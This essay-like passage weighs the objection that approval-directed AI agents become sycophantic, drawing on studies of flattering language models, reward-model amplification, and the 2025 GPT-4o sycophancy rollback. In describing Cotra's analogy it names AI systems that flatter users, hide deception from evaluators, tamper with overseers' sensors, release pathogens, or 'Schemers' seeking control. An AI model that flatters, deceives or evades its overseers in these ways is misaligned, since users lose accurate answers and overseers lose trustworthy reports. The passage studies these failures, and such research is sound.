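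Nobody seems to have published the whole argument against approval-directed agents by name, so it has to be assembled from several writers. The sycophant comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, and can judge the applicants only by interviews and trials that an eight-year-old would think of. Three kinds of applicant can pass these trials: Saints, who want to serve the child's long-term interests; Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company for themselves.

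In one of Cotra's examples, a model that earns approval by making money for its customers learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent. The evaluators may later discover this and give the model lower ratings. Cotra thought it very unclear whether the lower ratings would make the model honest or only better at hiding its deception.

Some of her Sycophants are more ambitious than the objection requires. One secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly develop the cures. This plan has many steps, and Arthur would take the first only if Hugh would rate releasing a pathogen highly. The objection uses her point that fallible evaluators reward what looks good, but applies it to single replies.

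IssaRice quotes the doubt that approval-direction may just mean picking whatever gets the highest score, with the usual problems, unless someone specifies the mathematics that would replace this. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* discusses Christiano's design directly and asks what happens when a learned substitute for the overseer departs from the truth. It cites no evidence about sycophancy, though, and that evidence comes from studies of ordinary assistants.

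### Raters who could not look things up

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also attributed famous poems to whichever poet the user named, although each could identify the real poet when asked and so had the knowledge to correct the user.

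To find out whether raters had encouraged such behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowd-workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a regression on those labels correctly predicted the crowd-worker's choice for 71.3 per cent of the pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent, and the crowd-workers also favoured truthful replies.

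The team also ran best-of-N sampling, a procedure very close to Arthur's rule. A model wrote up to 32 replies to a prompt, a second model predicted how highly each would be rated, and the system kept the one with the highest predicted rating. Because this procedure involves no planning, it tests the claim that sycophancy can arise in a single step. The second model was the one Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, and it was trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI's judgments of harmlessness.

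Choosing replies by predicted approval increased one kind of sycophancy and reduced two others. With more replies to choose from, the system gave more biased feedback on users' work, but it became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a wrong attribution.

A further experiment compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive replies that agreed with the user, each chosen from 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's predictor scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

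Five crowd-workers then compared each pair of replies, one correcting the misconception with an explanation and the other agreeing with it. None of the workers was the user with the misconception, and they could not use the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### When selection amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model agree more. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the reply's predicted rating and β is how strongly training favors high ratings. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average e^(βr) than corrections.

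This differs from having a higher average rating. Suppose a model agrees with Hugh about his tooth 30 per cent of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing replies score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 5, so agreeing replies average 0.5. Gentle training, with β = 0.1, lowers the rate of agreement to 29 per cent, but training with β = 1 raises it to 71 per cent, because the exponential gives the charming reply so much weight.

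Arthur's rule is the extreme case because it always takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the charming reply is an option, Arthur gives it, no matter how good the average correction is.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often predicted ratings favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models, which predict raters' preferences, gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

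As N increased, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic replies more often on those prompts and less often on the others, which were the majority. The study therefore supports a limited version of the objection, in which the approval rule makes a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others. The effect also disappears when the model is so confident in its answer that it almost never agrees with the mistake.

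### Thumbs-up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, so the approval came from the people the model was flattering.

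OpenAI combines several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. Its early assessment was that the changes in this update had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suggests, though, that one reward can restrain sycophancy while another encourages it.

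Before the launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model and know OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, felt that something was slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

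### Models that agree before anyone rates them

The objection is weaker if assistants would be sycophantic anyway. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict ordinary text (pre-training), then to imitate good replies to instructions (fine-tuning), and only then to favour replies that raters prefer (preference training).

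The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses just before and just after preference training.

| Kind of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

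Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewarded answers a computer could check and did not use anyone's approval. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points.

Language models did the scoring, and such scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users asked a question instead of asserting something. But Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern on three quite different tests, so the wording of one test is unlikely to explain their result.

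They also looked for the source in the training data. In each model, they found a direction of internal activity associated with agreeing with users, and measured how strongly examples from each training stage activated it. On average, fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

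Approval cannot be entirely ruled out as a cause. In all three model families, replies marked as better in the preference data activated this direction more strongly, on average, than replies marked as worse. Leading AI models that had already gone through preference training also wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have indirectly picked up some of the tastes of those models' raters.

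Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. They pointed out that training would have removed the sycophancy if the predictor had strongly penalized it, but the sycophancy remained. This supports a more cautious second premise, that training on ordinary ratings often fails to remove sycophancy, though it may not cause most of it. That is enough for a critic who only wants to show that approval does not guarantee honesty.

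### What users approve of

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked users directly. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, another to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline got no such instructions. All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a general knowledge test.

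The versions differed much more when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7 and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7.

Two hundred people in the United States then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

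An agent that chose among these four versions by users' approval would therefore reject the most accurate one. But it would have little reason to choose extreme sycophancy, since the ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline's. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time.

The study can't show that people prefer falsehoods. It measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. Users may have disliked how the objective version corrected them rather than the corrections themselves.

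### Time and knowledge

Much of this evidence concerns approval that people give quickly, such as a thumbs-up or a rating at the end of a chat. Such evidence fits the version of Arthur that learns from whatever numbers Hugh enters, and a critic can use that version without misreading Christiano. It does not fit the 2014 rule or V(a), which both require reflection.

More time would not always help. Hugh could discover his mistake about the tooth in an hour because he could read about it. The crowd-workers in the misconception experiment could not look anything up, and they might have thought for a week without learning which reply was true. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that hurried raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but they did not vary how much time or help the raters had.

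The objection therefore depends more on what the overseer knows. It applies only if the overseer knows less than the agent about the matter, as when a user has the wrong poet in mind. Christiano's 2015 essay on Arbital rules this out by requiring the overseer to know everything the AI knows. The 2014 rule does not mention the overseer's knowledge, so a critic may assume that Hugh remains ignorant even after thinking at length.

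The misconception experiment gives some idea of how much an overseer's knowledge matters. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 of its replies to each misconception and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the replies selected by Claude 2's predictor were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal predictor that always rated truthful replies above sycophantic ones. The ideal predictor would have selected any truthful reply available, so in the remaining cases the model had presumably not written one. An overseer who knew the truth would therefore have removed about two-thirds of the sycophancy, and no overseer could have removed the rest by choosing among those replies.

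Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that runs into the same problem. They prove that developers can stop training from increasing sycophancy, with the least possible change to training's other effects, by subtracting a penalty from the rating of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. But whoever applies the penalty has to know that the belief is false. If Hugh supplies the ratings and thinks his tooth has healed, he won't penalize a reply that agrees with him.

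Knowledge may not be enough either. Hugh could learn all about dead nerves and still enjoy hearing that his poem is wonderful, even though on reflection he might not want to reward that praise.

### The person and the rating

In both the GPT-4o episode and the 2026 user study, people judged replies addressed to them. Christiano's texts allow this, since Hugh is usually both the person Arthur serves and the person whose opinion Arthur predicts.

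Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt and so prefer the reply that repeats it. They did not test the conjecture, but it suggests using a separate rater, who may not share the mistake. If Olga, the company's rater, knows some dentistry, she rates the correction above the agreeing reply whatever Hugh thinks of his tooth.

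The defence is only partial, because the crowd-workers who chose between replies to misconceptions were independent of the user, and some still preferred the false reply. The defence also makes Arthur answer to Olga, which Hugh may not want when the question is about his own tastes.

Predicting Hugh's ratings instead of recording them protects him only from an agent that changes him to get a higher rating. It doesn't prevent sycophancy, because Arthur can agree with what Hugh already believes, such as that the tooth has healed. Hugh would rate the agreeing reply 0.8, so Arthur gives the same reply whether it predicts his rating or collects it.

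The critic's objection therefore requires only that the predicted person makes mistakes, even if nobody has recorded any ratings. In practice, recorded ratings matter because they determine whose approval a machine learns to predict. The reward models in these studies also predict approval, but they learned from hurried or poorly informed raters.

A predictor with that training can still sometimes predict how a better judge would rate replies. Sharma and colleagues got Claude 2's predictor to consistently choose less sycophantic replies without collecting new ratings. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them.

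This resembles the easiest case in the 2014 essay on Arbital, where the system understands ordinary language and developers can replace Hugh just by describing a more capable overseer. Christiano also suggested combining example ratings with other facts about approval. The results from the modified predictor show that this can help, although it still chose fewer truthful replies than the ideal predictor.

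### The reply and its results

The sycophancy objection is weaker if Hugh follows Christiano's advice and rates actions by their expected consequences. He should then not reward a reply for being pleasant to read, and he should give a low rating to flattery he recognizes.

But Hugh can rate both replies by their expected consequences and still prefer the harmful one. If he wrongly believes the tooth has healed, he expects the agreeing reply to save him a pointless visit and the correction to waste his morning. The texts allow this reading, since "expected" means what Hugh expects.

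Letting the rater see what happens would correct many such ratings. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier account of the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, in which simulated hindsight led to better purchases, support the same idea.

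Cotra's Ponzi scheme shows how this can fail. The customers see results, as account statements with excellent returns, and they approve for months before the scheme collapses. Her Sycophants may even tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to check what has happened. Arthur would have to do that in one step, or in several steps that Hugh would approve of individually, so its rule gives some protection. The rule gives less protection against a misleading account statement, because that is a single document Arthur could produce in one step.

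In some tasks, the results would not distinguish honest help from sycophantic help. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four assistants. People who used the objective assistant added more text than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but a language model grading the final emails found no significant difference in quality. An overseer who rated the assistants only by the emails would have had no reason to prefer the objective one.

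### How far a better overseer answers the objection

A defender can reply that Christiano's overseer reflects, knows what the agent knows and judges by consequences, so he never proposed following whatever people like. By that standard, a flattered user or a crowd-worker without internet access is the wrong overseer, and the failures of assistants that learn from them are weak evidence about how Arthur, Christiano's hypothetical agent, would behave.

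This reply describes the 2014 rule and V(a) correctly, but a defender who gives it has to accept the objection's conclusion. If only a reflective and informed overseer keeps approval honest, then choosing one action at a time does not do so by itself. Christiano would probably accept this, because he treated informed oversight as an unsolved problem.

The critic's stronger reply is that nobody can collect ratings from an ideal Hugh. The versions that developers can build learn from people with limited time and knowledge. Christiano hoped AI assistants would inform these people well enough. Thumbs-up ratings come from people without that help, so they provide little evidence about whether his hope was reasonable, but they do show what happens when developers leave the help out.

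How soon people notice a failure also bears on Christiano's claim that approval-direction fails gracefully. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and started withdrawing it on Monday. That was quick, but users had already received the update. Milder sycophancy has lasted much longer. The baseline model in the 2026 user study was not instructed to flatter anyone, yet it abandoned many correct answers under pressure, and people rated it well.

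Another defence is that ordinary human raters are good enough if they pay attention. One critic of the sycophancy evidence argues that developers could train most of this behaviour away by telling raters to look out for it, showing them good and bad examples, and including prompts that tempt a model to agree. On this view, human feedback fails seriously only when people can't recognize a bad reply even with AI help, and most people can recognize the problem when an assistant apologizes for a correct answer.

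Shapira and colleagues' mathematics gives this some support. In the standard method, a reward model converts the share of raters who prefer one reply to another into log-odds, the logarithm of the share in favour divided by the share against. Suppose raters compare an agreeing reply with ten corrections. Sixty per cent prefer it to each of nine corrections, but only 1 per cent prefer it to the tenth, which makes the mistake obvious. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly below zero. The reward model therefore scores corrections higher on average, even though most raters preferred the agreeing reply in nine of the ten comparisons. A few near-unanimous judgments from attentive raters can outweigh many careless ones, at least when training optimises only weakly for reward.

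But developers can't train the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT to rate carefully, so this defence means relying less on users' ratings. It also doesn't help with the hardest misconceptions, where even a rater who is looking for sycophancy may not know which reply is false. Those cases will become more common as systems learn things that few people know, unless the overseer's assistants learn them too.

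Hugh's opinion of sycophancy in general could also matter. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness in AI more often than for any other value. Hugh may well rate "agree with me even when I'm wrong" at 0.1, but rate the reply that wrongly agrees with him about his tooth at 0.8. Christiano argued in 2014 that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he approves of. Here Hugh is not coherent, and the essay has no rule for whether Arthur should follow Hugh's opinion of the habit or of the reply.
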